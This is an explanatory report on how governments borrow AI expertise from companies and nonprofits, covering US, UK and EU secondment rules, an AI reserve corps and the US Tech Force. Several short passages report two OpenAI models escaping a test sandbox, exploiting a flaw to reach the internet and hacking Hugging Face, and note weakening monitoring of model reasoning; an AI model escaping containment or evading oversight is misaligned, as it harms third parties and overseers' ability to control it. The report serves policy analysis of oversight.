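# Public-private partnerships for AI regulation: seconded experts, shared model testing and the training of regulators

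## What regulators need to know about frontier AI, and why they lack it

In a public-private partnership for AI regulation, a company, university or nonprofit gives a public body something it lacks for overseeing AI: an expert on loan, early access to a model, or a course for officials. The outside partner mostly provides knowledge, whereas in road building or health care the phrase usually means that a company finances and runs something for the state.

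Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The boundary moves as better models appear, and developers have considerable influence over where it lies. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that companies' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means in European enforcement. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order tells security agencies to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order gives no public definition of the term.

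Regulatory capacity means the staff, skills, information, money and tools that a public body needs to regulate. A government can give a regulator wide powers but little capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades AI policies partly on capacity, and reserves the top grade for policies that guarantee long-term funding and include plans to recruit, keep and train specialists. One quick way to add capacity is secondment, in which a company, university or nonprofit (the lending organisation) lends an employee to another organisation and expects them to return.

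### Regulators and testing institutes

Whether a public body can compel a company or only ask partly determines how much it depends on partners. A regulator, such as a data protection authority or a financial supervisor, has legal power to make or enforce rules. A testing institute runs evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) for a government, but it cannot force a company to hand anything over. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both jobs for cars. It crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with AI, where American developers agree to testing voluntarily.

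Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

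The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the British government and tests AI models. Its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for technical staff, lists pre-release access to several frontier models among the attractions of the job. Companies can withhold that access. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic gave AISI no access to its model Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

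The American testing institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, for instance in cyberattacks or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence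 (CAISSI)*.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

Whatever its powers, a regulator must be able to understand a company's safety report. Developers publish one with most major models, often called a "system card". Martino Lena takes an example from the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when testers make such requests to measure its abilities, they can't tell from a refusal whether it is unable to help or able but unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable whenever it declined. This risks overstating the danger in order to avoid missing it. The choice is defensible, and OpenAI disclosed it to some extent, but a reader who takes the score at face value will misread it. An outsider would need the raw results and a conversation with the people who chose the rule to know how much it changed the score.

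To judge an evaluation properly, a regulator may have to repeat it. That requires the questions, the model, enough computing power to run it, and the details of the set-up: which instructions and tools the company gave the model, how many attempts it allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. Company staff know these details because they built the test. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so testers don't need the developer's permission. The American institute assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For closed models, the developer controls access before release, so a government tester who relies on a voluntary agreement needs the company's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations that companies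 produce or on outside testers that companies select, which is an overstatement because AISI and CAISI also run their own tests.

Questioning engineers is hard because the official has to know what to ask. The AI Office can demand documents, but some of the relevant reasoning may never have been written down. Martino Lena describes judgment that exists only as informal practice inside a handful of laboratories. For example, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. An official might ask what evidence of alignment the company had that did not depend on reading the model's reasoning. Judging the answer would take someone who has worked on that kind of monitoring, and most such people work for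 developers.

An overseer also has to recognise an incident, ideally before it becomes public. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first documented case of its kind. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao [高], 2026). An outside body has neither the logs of what a model did during a test nor the developer's experience in telling odd behaviour from ordinary behaviour, unless the company shares them.

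Martino Lena argues that extra experts would still grade models against standards that the companies set, and that no advance in testing methods can decide what counts as "harmful". She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgments arise, and that companies record their decisions on it. Her argument limits what seconded experts can achieve, but the Office would still need them, since somebody there would have to know where those points are.

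### Why governments lack the knowledge

Pay is the easiest cause to measure. The table below compares advertised salaries for government testers with those for similar work at companies. The British government salaries come from AISI's recruitment notice, and the American ones from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a vacancy that closed in February 2026. The company salaries come from OpenAI's advertisement for an engineer to work on frontier evaluations and from Anthropic's vacancies for safety researchers, as listed on Built In for London (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*) and on FastAIJobs for the United States.

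| Role | Advertised annual pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, UK | £65,000–£145,000 | AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic safety researcher, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Built In |
| CAISSI frontier assessment, US | $121,785–$197,200 | NIST |
| OpenAI evaluations engineer, San Francisco | $205,000–$380,000, plus equity | OpenAI |
| Anthropic safety researcher, US | $350,000–$500,000 | FastAIJobs |

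The top of AISI's pay range is a little more than half the bottom of Anthropic's London range. Even that top figure of £145,000 includes a £70,395 "technical allowance" on top of a civil service base salary of £74,605. AISI's pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base adds about £21,600, which narrows the gap slightly, but Anthropic's equity widens it again.

In the United States, public and private pay ranges for evaluation work do not overlap, since the best-paid CAISI assessor earns less than the lowest figure in OpenAI's advertisement. The top CAISI salary, $197,200, is also the ceiling on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) shows that in San Francisco an employee in the highest grade reaches that ceiling at the third of ten steps. The ceiling rises slowly, and in December 2025 NIST offered a research scientist at the institute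 up to $195,200, only $2,000 less than in the February vacancy. An earlier Anthropic advertisement for its American safety role gave $315,000 to $340,000, well under the later range, though the later range is wider and may include more senior people.

Besides money, security and degree requirements are obstacles to hiring. Citing a "severe shortage of candidates", NIST used a fast-track procedure that skips the ranking of applicants for one cyber specialist vacancy at the American institute. Applicants needed a current top-secret clearance because the work requires immediate access to classified intelligence. That rules out most engineers who have spent their careers at software companies. Applicants also had to prove with transcripts that they held a degree with specified amounts of computing or mathematics, whereas Anthropic accepts equivalent experience for its London safety role. According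 to the AI Security Institute, British vetting, for posts that need it, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and ten or more for the highest clearance. Security rules like these protect secrets, but they also slow recruitment and exclude people whom a company could hire immediately.

Public bodies also compete with one another for specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the EU's institutions and its member states are building their oversight teams at the same time and drawing on the same few people. The shortage is worst for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools, because the field is so new that few people know how to evaluate them.

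Higher salaries would not solve the problem of trade secrets. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, lists intellectual property protection among the barriers that keep regulators from the information they need. Training methods, unreleased models and internal test results are confidential. An engineer who leaves a developer for a government post brings general skills but immediately loses access to the developer's current results.

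Regulators' skills also go out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites former US trade regulator Maureen Ohlhausen's point that, as an industry evolves, what a regulator has learned about it "can quickly become stale". In AI this takes months. In July 2026 OpenAI's flagship model was Sol. By the start of November, Martino Lena was analysing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor. An official who had learned over the summer to check models by reading their reasoning had a less effective method by autumn. Company staff see such changes while a model is still in development, but outsiders have to wait for its release unless the company gives them early access.

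### Learning from the companies under regulation

The people best able to inform a regulator therefore often work for the firms it regulates. Universities, nonprofits and AISI itself also employ people who can test models well, so Von Knebel somewhat overstates the case when he places nearly all of the necessary expertise inside those firms. His claim holds better for knowledge of what developers are building now and have not yet released. A regulator that refuses help from companies has to rely on what they choose to publish or what it knows to demand, but accepting their help risks regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on economic research to argue that a firm's expertise is hard to separate from its self-interest.

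Von Knebel concludes that regulators have to engage with industry and that the open question is how. He also warns that a public body that gets outside knowledge without building its own may end up more dependent than before. This risk applies to any use of borrowed experts.

Governments have mostly tried four arrangements. The simplest is a staff loan, in which an organisation lends one person to a public body for a limited time. Placement programmes work on a larger scale, recruiting engineers from companies and finding them posts in government. Under a testing agreement, the engineers stay at their company, which gives government evaluators access to its model, sometimes before public release (pre-deployment access). Training programmes are meant to make officials less dependent on outside experts, although the teachers may come from the same companies.

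## How an expert is lent to government: contracts, pay and time limits

The parties to a staff loan have to agree on who pays, what the expert may do and when the loan ends. They also need a legal exemption from the open competition that governments normally use to fill jobs, and these exemptions differ in which employers they allow to lend staff. American law makes lending fairly easy for universities and many nonprofits but mostly excludes companies, including those that build frontier models.

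*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), by the Institute for Law & AI, an American think tank, compares the main federal routes. It covers how fast the government could bring in AI specialists during a national security crisis, so it gives speed more weight than an agency planning an ordinary two-year loan would. Three routes looked promising. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets certain organisations lend staff to federal agencies. An agency can also appoint an outsider to a temporary federal job as an "expert" or "consultant". The third route is Schedule A, a set of job categories that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human-resources agency, has exempted from competitive hiring. The table follows the institute's comparison, with the pay ceilings updated to 2026.

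| | IPA assignment | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible lenders | Universities, qualifying nonprofits, federally funded research centres, state, local and tribal governments; no companies | Any employer, or none | Any employer, or none, in most categories; one category takes only university faculty |
| Cost-sharing | Agency pays all, some or none | None, but the expert may waive pay | None; agency pays the full federal salary |
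| Pay ceiling | No federal cap where the lender keeps paying its own salary; federal pay scale for those who take a federal appointment | $164,301 a year, or $629.84 a day | Generally the federal pay scale, up to $197,200 |
| Permitted work | Wide; may lead projects but not supervise federal staff | May lead the project; no supervising, final policy decisions, regular staff work or covering for shortages | Broad, but varies by category |
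| Duration | Up to 2 years, plus up to 2 more | Up to 1 year at a time, renewable within limits; no limit for irregular work | From 30 days (plus 30) to 4 years; some irregular work can continue indefinitely |
| Time to hire | Usually 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Can be quick, but internal reviews may slow it | Usually weeks or months |

Only the IPA creates a loan strictly speaking, because the lending organisation is a party to the agreement. Under the expert and Schedule A rules, the agency deals with the individual, who may arrange separately to keep the outside job and go back to it.

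Schedule A's time limits vary by category. For a "critical hiring need", an agency can appoint someone for 30 days and extend once for another 30. University faculty can serve up to 130 working days a year. A category for fellowships and industry exchange programmes allows up to four years, but the agency has to set up the programme first. OPM can add categories without going to Congress. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a considerable advantage, since changing the IPA or the expert rules would generally take legislation.

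### A researcher from a nonprofit evaluator

If the American testing institute, CAISI, wanted to borrow a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for serious safety risks, CAISI's managers would have to start the process. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide for agencies, tells them to arrange loans to benefit both organisations, not to suit an employee's personal wishes. The researcher must still consent, and must have held a career position at METR for at least 90 days.

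If no agency has borrowed staff from METR before, CAISI has to certify it as an eligible lender. The federal regulation on these loans, the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), requires METR to submit its articles of incorporation, its bylaws and a statement of nonprofit status from the tax authority. METR must also show that one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A nonprofit evaluator that worked almost entirely with AI companies might have trouble showing this. The Institute for Law & AI thinks METR is likely to qualify, as is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control.

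Certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it without repeating the paperwork. But an agency can't certify an organisation until it has a particular person to borrow, so the first loan from any nonprofit is the slowest.

CAISI, METR and the researcher then sign a written agreement, which OPM doesn't need to approve. The agreement covers the goals of the assignment, supervision, leave, how costs are divided, the conflict-of-interest laws that apply and how the researcher will use the new skills afterwards. It should also guarantee a return to the old job or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority.

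The researcher can join CAISSI on "detail", remaining METR's employee for most purposes, or take a temporary federal appointment. An appointee becomes a federal employee and normally starts at the bottom of the relevant pay grade, although the agency can offer more to someone with superior qualifications. A detail usually suits a well-paid specialist better. If CAISSI assigns project-specific duties rather than an established federal post, METR keeps paying the usual salary and CAISSI can reimburse all, some or none of it. For example, if METR paid $240,000 a year and CAISSI reimbursed half, the researcher's income would stay the same and CAISSI would spend $120,000 on salary, slightly less than the lowest figure it has advertised for its own assessors.

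According to OPM, the organisation that benefits more should pay more of the cost, with exceptions for those that can't afford it. A charitable foundation can cover METR's share by giving METR the money. It probably couldn't give the money directly to CAISSI, because most agencies lack the legal power to accept such gifts.

At CAISSI the researcher can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but can't write a federal employee's annual appraisal, take disciplinary action or award a bonus. The loan can last two years, with an extension of up to two more. After four continuous years the researcher has to spend at least 12 months back at METR before another loan, and a gap of 60 days or less doesn't reset the four-year count. Either organisation can end the arrangement at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. It ends automatically if the researcher leaves METR.

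Agencies are also not supposed to offer permanent jobs to people they have borrowed. This reassures lenders, who might otherwise refuse to take part for fear of losing staff. But it means CAISSI has to send home someone it may have spent months clearing and training, and it keeps only what that person has taught colleagues or written down.

The estimate of three to six months from paperwork to start date is based on *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal staffing. New frontier models appear on about the same timescale, so an agency that asked for a specialist in one model could easily receive her after the release of the next. Much of a good tester's skill carries over to new models, but the delay makes the IPA a poor way to get help with a particular launch. Lawyers on both sides work faster when they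 can copy an earlier agreement. OPM thinks agencies use the programme too little.

### Why companies can't lend under the IPA

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act mainly serves exchanges between levels of government. Congress added universities and "other organizations", meaning associations of state and local governments or their officials, nonprofits that serve governments or universities, and federally funded research centres such as those that MITRE and RAND run. The Act has no category for businesses.

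Public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, don't qualify either. They are for-profit companies that commit to a public purpose as well as to their shareholders. This commitment doesn't make them nonprofits for tax purposes, so they can't supply the statement the regulation requires. OpenAI combines a nonprofit with a for-profit business, so its eligibility is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI says it would depend partly on which of the two employs the candidate. Independent researchers are also ineligible because they have no organisation to lend them.

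The exclusion matters more for some skills than for others. Nonprofits and universities have good people in model evaluation and in defending models against deliberate manipulation, but most of the people who stop misuse of live products, for instance by spotting users trying to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, work for companies. An agency that relied on the IPA alone could put together a decent testing team but would struggle to find anyone who had run a frontier model's defences while millions of people were using it.

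### An engineer from a company

A company engineer working temporarily at CAISI would probably be appointed as an expert or consultant. Congress has authorized nearly all federal agencies to make such appointments. The regulations define an expert as someone whose skill in a difficult field exceeds that of ordinarily competent people, and an experienced frontier-model engineer should easily meet this definition.

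Recruitment can be haphazard. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Federal Trade Commission's inspector general found that the agency, which enforces competition and consumer law, had no documented process for finding unpaid experts and consultants. It had only nine unpaid positions in the 2021 financial year. The inspector general recommended a written agreement with each appointee about duties, which would add some of the IPA's paperwork to a route that appeals mainly because it is informal.

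Pay is a bigger obstacle. OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay* sets the ceiling at the top step of the highest grade on the main federal pay scale, without the supplement that other federal staff receive for living in an expensive city. The institute put this at about $163,000 in 2025. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) raises it to $164,301, and My Federal Retirement (2026) reports that President Trump's pay plan would keep it there in 2027. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) converts the ceiling to $629.84 a day. NIST suggests starting at the bottom step of a grade, which is $484.48 a day even in the highest grade, but allows more where documents justify matching a private salary. The annual ceiling is about $41,000 below the lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisement for an evaluations engineer. An agency can exceed the ceiling only if Congress has given it separate authority.

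The engineer can instead agree in writing, before starting, to work without government pay. Federal employees normally can't accept private pay for government work, but unpaid experts are exempt, so the company can keep paying the engineer's full salary. A developer would then be paying the whole cost of one of the government's advisers on frontier AI.

Even unpaid experts generally come under the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, which can cause difficulties for anyone with shares in an AI company.

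Experts face tighter limits on their work than IPA researchers do. They can direct the project they came for, but GSA's *Appointment of Consultants to FACA*, guidance from the agency that manages federal property and purchasing, bars them from supervisory work, final policy decisions and any place in the chain of command. They also can't do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. Since CAISSI already employs people to evaluate models, an engineer couldn't be brought in just to run the standard tests. Advising on a kind of failure the staff had never seen would be easier to justify. The rule stops agencies from replacing permanent staff with temporary ones, but it also makes it harder for a small testing institute to get help, because it often needs more people to do the same work as its existing staff.

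How long an expert may serve depends on the hours worked. An expert on call, with no regular schedule, can serve indefinitely. One who works up to 1,040 hours a year, about half of full time, can be reappointed repeatedly, for up to a year each time. An expert who works more than that is usually limited to two years in total. A company could therefore release an engineer for a day or two a week over a long period more easily than full time for three straight years.

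Schedule A avoids some of these problems. The engineer could do the same work as regular staff and earn up to $197,200 in a city such as San Francisco. But the agency would have to pay the salary itself, and the category best suited to an urgent shortage limits service to 60 days in any 12 months.

Agencies sometimes hire the company instead and use its staff as contractors, who face fewer personal conflict-of-interest rules. Contractors can't make discretionary decisions for the government, and the agency needs its own employees who understand the subject well enough to check the contractors' work. Choosing a supplier under the normal purchasing rules can take up to two years.

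### Security clearance and citizenship

Some seconded experts don't need a security clearance, since CAISI's remit includes unclassified evaluations. But an expert who needs to see intelligence, for example on how a foreign group uses AI in cyberattacks, must have one, regardless of the legal route used to bring them in.

A Secret clearance usually takes several months. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence kept under additional controls, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. An expert on a two-year loan who applied on the first day could spend half the loan waiting for clearance. Agencies can grant interim clearances after an initial check, which saves several months, but some restrict the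 holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Agencies are supposed to honour one another's clearances, but the transfer can take weeks or months.

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access to classified material, and one Schedule A category lets agencies hire them when no qualified citizen is available. Neither is a substitute for a full clearance. The restriction rules out a large part of the field. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI doctorates awarded by American universities.

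Agencies also often reject applicants who have used an illegal drug within the previous year. This includes marijuana, even in states that have legalised it, because it remains illegal under federal law. Some agencies look back further than others, so one may reject a candidate whom another would accept.

These requirements tend to favour the employers that the IPA already covers. Federally funded research centres have many staff with security clearances. Nonprofits that study AI safety may employ a higher share of citizens than the large companies, partly because fewer nonprofits can afford to sponsor visas.

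### How Britain and the European Commission arrange loans

In Britain, a 2010 act also requires departments to select civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) explains this requirement in detail. The commission, which is independent of ministers, allows ten exceptions, including one for secondments and one for highly specialist skills. Its article *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

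The exception for secondments covers loans of up to two years, according to Law Insider's *Inward secondment agreement template* (2020), a model contract for people coming into the civil service. The exception's wording doesn't exclude secondments from companies, so a British department can use it to borrow an engineer from a developer as well as a researcher from a university. An American agency needs the IPA for the researcher and a different procedure for the engineer. The approval a British department needs depends on the seniority, salary and length of the appointment (Civil Service Commission, 2024), and some senior posts require the commission's consent in advance.

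Departments appointed 4,498 people through the exceptions in 2024–25, about 7 percent of all recruits, according to the Civil Service Commission. That total covers all ten exceptions and every profession, so it doesn't show how many were AI specialists on loan.

The European Commission normally borrows its "seconded national experts" from national, regional or local administrations or from intergovernmental organisations. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) says this is to protect the Commission's independence from private interests. Officials can make case-by-case exceptions for other public-sector bodies and for independent universities and research organisations that don't distribute profits, but not for companies. The commissioner in charge of personnel can still approve an ineligible employer in exceptional cases, but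 has to report regularly to the other commissioners on the use of that power. The decision is still in force, and the European Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026), a notice from February, relies on it.

These rules also determine whom the AI Office can borrow as a national expert. A specialist from a French ministry would qualify easily, and one from a nonprofit research institute might. An engineer from the French developer Mistral would need the commissioner's special approval. Borrowing from national administrations keeps company influence out, but it adds no expertise to the public sector as a whole. If the AI Office borrows one of the few people at a national authority who can evaluate an AI agent, the authority loses that person's skills during the secondment.

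The procedure is also more diplomatic than the American one, because a member state's permanent representation in Brussels, in effect its embassy to the EU, forwards the application and then exchanges letters with the Commission to confirm the loan. The expert needs at least three years of relevant experience and 12 months with the current employer, compared with 90 days under the IPA. Experts must normally be citizens of an EU country, a European Free Trade Association country such as Norway, or certain countries negotiating to join the EU.

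The home employer pays the expert's salary and social security throughout the secondment. The Commission may add a living allowance, but only for posts advertised with one, according to a European Commission vacancy notice. The two sides don't negotiate who reimburses whom, as they do in the United States, so the scheme is expensive for a small university or nonprofit that can't spare a salary for two years.

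A first secondment lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can extend it to four years, and in exceptional cases to six. Both the Commission and the employer usually have to give three months' notice to end a secondment early, but an employer can recall its expert at once if its essential interests require it. After a full four-year secondment, the same person must wait six years before returning, compared with 12 months under the IPA.

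Seconded experts assist Commission officials and can't act as managers, even to stand in temporarily for their own boss. They attend outside meetings as part of a delegation led by an official, or alone as observers. To represent the Commission on their own, they need specific written instructions from the head of their department. A seconded specialist at the AI Office could therefore suggest questions for a developer's engineers and ask them as part of an official's delegation, but would need those instructions to hold the meeting alone. American agencies can give experts more responsibility, because an IPA researcher can run a project from day to day.

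### A reserve corps of cleared experts

All these arrangements are slow to set up, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that the United States should do the slow preparation before it needs the experts. It proposes a national AI reserve corps drawn from companies, universities and nonprofits. Members would keep their normal jobs, obtain clearances in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. In a crisis the government could call them up for up to 130 days a year, with job protection similar to that of military reservists. One crisis the institute imagined in 2025 was an AI agent that escaped its intended limits and spread across networks. The Hugging Face break-in eight months later makes such planning look less speculative.

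The main argument for a reserve is speed, since a person with a clearance and a signed contract could start within days. Reservists would also keep their skills current at their employers' expense, and a single office could assign them, so agencies wouldn't bid against one another for the same people in an emergency. Clearances would add a modest cost of about $2.5 million for 500 people, as a first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggests a similar part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, a federal placement programme for technologists. It proposes $100 million for a pilot at the Pentagon, to cover pay and clearances.

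During the Cold War the United States kept a National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of volunteers, largely from industry, who were to join the government in a national emergency. The government never activated it. A 1983 review found low membership, uneven recruitment and training, very little money and vague job assignments, and the scheme lapsed when the Cold War ended. An AI reserve could easily decline in the same way if several years passed without a call-up.

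Employers might also refuse to release staff when the government needs them most. A developer whose model had caused the crisis would want to keep its best security people, and so would competitors that feared their models had the same flaw. Job protection would help employees who wanted to go, but it wouldn't make companies eager to release them. Former officials also told the institute that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge, so the institute strongly emphasizes joint exercises.

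Choosing an agency to run the corps is also difficult. NIST has expertise in AI through CAISI but little experience of emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security has that experience, but several researchers at frontier companies told the institute that they would be less likely to join a programme run by the department.

A reserve would do little for routine oversight, because reading safety reports, repeating evaluations and following a developer from one model to the next all need people who work on them most of the year.

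### Opening the IPA to companies

Letting companies lend staff under the IPA would help more with that everyday work. An AI developer's engineer could then join the government on the same terms as a METR researcher, keeping their existing salary, with shared costs, a guaranteed job to return to and freedom to work alongside regular staff. The Institute for Law & AI would prefer a new hiring power specifically for AI security experts, but considers a wider IPA a reasonable alternative.

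The main objection is that companies could use the loans to influence the officials who oversee them. Senator Chuck Grassley has launched a review of how the existing programme places privately employed people in federal roles. Borrowed engineers might also see the secrets of their employers' rivals. And a company that could withdraw its engineers at any time, as IPA lenders can, would have power over an agency that depended on them.

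The institute replies that crisis work is short and technical, which leaves little room to shape policy. That argument is persuasive for an engineer who spends two weeks tracing how an AI agent got out of a test environment. It is much less persuasive for an ordinary IPA loan, which can last four years and in which the engineer might help decide how CAISI scores the models of the company they will return to.

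As safeguards, the institute would shorten assignments, require a report to Congress on each use of the power, and bar the lent experts from making rules or discretionary policy. Congress could also restrict the loans to AI security specialists whom an agency can't otherwise find. The institute is wary of allowing loans only during a declared emergency, because agencies might stretch the definition of an emergency and couldn't recruit anyone beforehand.

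The Pentagon has had its own exchange programme with private companies since Congress approved one in the defence act for 2017. The America First Policy Institute wants to extend it to AI jobs across the federal government, and not only for emergencies. The programme's survival shows that the legal difficulties are manageable. It is weaker evidence about whether company influence can be managed, because the Pentagon deals with technology companies largely as a customer, while CAISSI has to judge their products. The Institute for Law & AI recommends finding out how the Pentagon handles the ethical problems of using company staff before other agencies copy the programme.

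## Programmes that place company engineers in government

Arranging staff loans one at a time is slow, so several governments also recruit technologists in groups and then find posts for them. Such programmes could strengthen AI oversight if some recruits joined a regulator or testing institute. So far, nearly all the posts that officials have described involve building or protecting the government's own software, and few recruits come from companies that build frontier models.

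The table compares two government programmes with two American fellowships that foundations pay for.

| Programme | Size | Length | Who pays | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | About 500 at work by November 2026; 1,000 planned | 2 years | Host agencies | Government software, data and cybersecurity |
| Open-Source AI Fellowship, UK | 5 fellows named in January 2026 | 1 year | Meta, through a $1 million grant | Software for public services |
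| Horizon, US | Small cohorts | Up to 2 years | Foundations | Policy on AI and other new technologies |
| TechCongress, US | Small cohorts | About 1 year | Foundations | Technology policy in Congress |

### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 to "modernize the federal government". It named thirteen departments and several smaller agencies that would take recruits. One of the departments is Commerce, which contains the American testing institute, so the programme could in principle supply people to test frontier models.

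Most recruits are near the start of their careers. The agency where they work employs them and pays them $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*. This is generous for young federal staff; the US Digital Corps, an earlier programme for the same age group, started its fellows in Washington on $86,000. In Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), an insider said that applicants lacked the experience normal for such a senior pay grade and that their salaries might affect morale in the teams they joined. The bottom of the Tech Force range is also about $28,000 above the lowest salary the testing institute advertised for its own assessors, so a recent graduate updating an agency's databases could earn more than a junior assessor of frontier models.

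The 29 original partner companies included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's public-sector arm, and OPM later added nine more, among them Scale AI and the coding company Cognition. Anthropic is on neither list. The partners offer training and mentors, nominate employees for temporary government service and help recruits find private-sector jobs afterwards. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* promises recruits an "exclusive recruiting fair" with these companies at the end of their two years.

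The engineers who come directly from companies are mostly managers, who are supposed to lead teams of younger recruits. They take unpaid leave and can keep shares they have earned but not yet received, an arrangement that worries ethics experts. In late May 2026 three or four were joining the government, the first of them at OPM. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) put the number still waiting for a suitable post at more than 15. Even together, these engineers would have been few compared with the 200 or so people the programme had hired by then.

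#### Slow hiring

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, hoped to have the first 1,000 people at work as early as the end of March 2026. By late May only ten had started. The number rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor still wants to recruit 1,000 people by the end of the year. To have them all at work by then, agencies would have to bring in about as many people in six weeks as they did in the previous six months.

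The delay occurred even though candidates were available. Kupor (2026) told agency heads on 2 June, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, that 1,829 vetted technology candidates were ready to be hired, including those in the Tech Force pool. OPM only recruits and screens people, so each agency still has to choose from OPM's list, make an offer, run background checks and give the new employee equipment and access.

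Several agencies struggled to bring in Tech Force recruits. Some personnel offices thought they had to give priority to federal workers who had lost their jobs, but that rule doesn't apply to the Schedule A appointments the Tech Force uses. The housing department had only reached background checks by late May, although its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, said he would take 50 to 100 recruits if he could. His counterpart at the Department of Energy, Dawn Zimmer, complained that getting new staff started took too long even after the Tech Force had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security-approval scheme for cloud software, wrote on LinkedIn that federal hiring preferences for military veterans had made recruitment difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

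In *US Tech Force*, a paper written soon after the first round of applications closed on 2 February 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had warned of delays. It was especially concerned that agencies had to find the money for recruits themselves. At the advertised salaries, 1,000 recruits would cost $150 million to $200 million a year before any spending on equipment or projects. Agencies could also waste time competing for the same candidates, and little-known ones would probably lose. LawAI suggested that Congress set money aside for the programme and that OPM match candidates to agencies, much as American hospitals match newly qualified doctors to training posts.

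LawAI based part of its warning on the Presidential Management Fellows, a scheme for graduates in which OPM also chose the finalists and left the hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the scheme ended in 2025, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Two likely reasons are that agencies had to pay an $8,000 fee for each person they hired, and that hiring was so slow that finalists took other offers while they waited. In June the Tech Force closely resembled that scheme, with far more approved candidates than working recruits. It has improved since then, and 500 people is a substantial number for a new federal programme.

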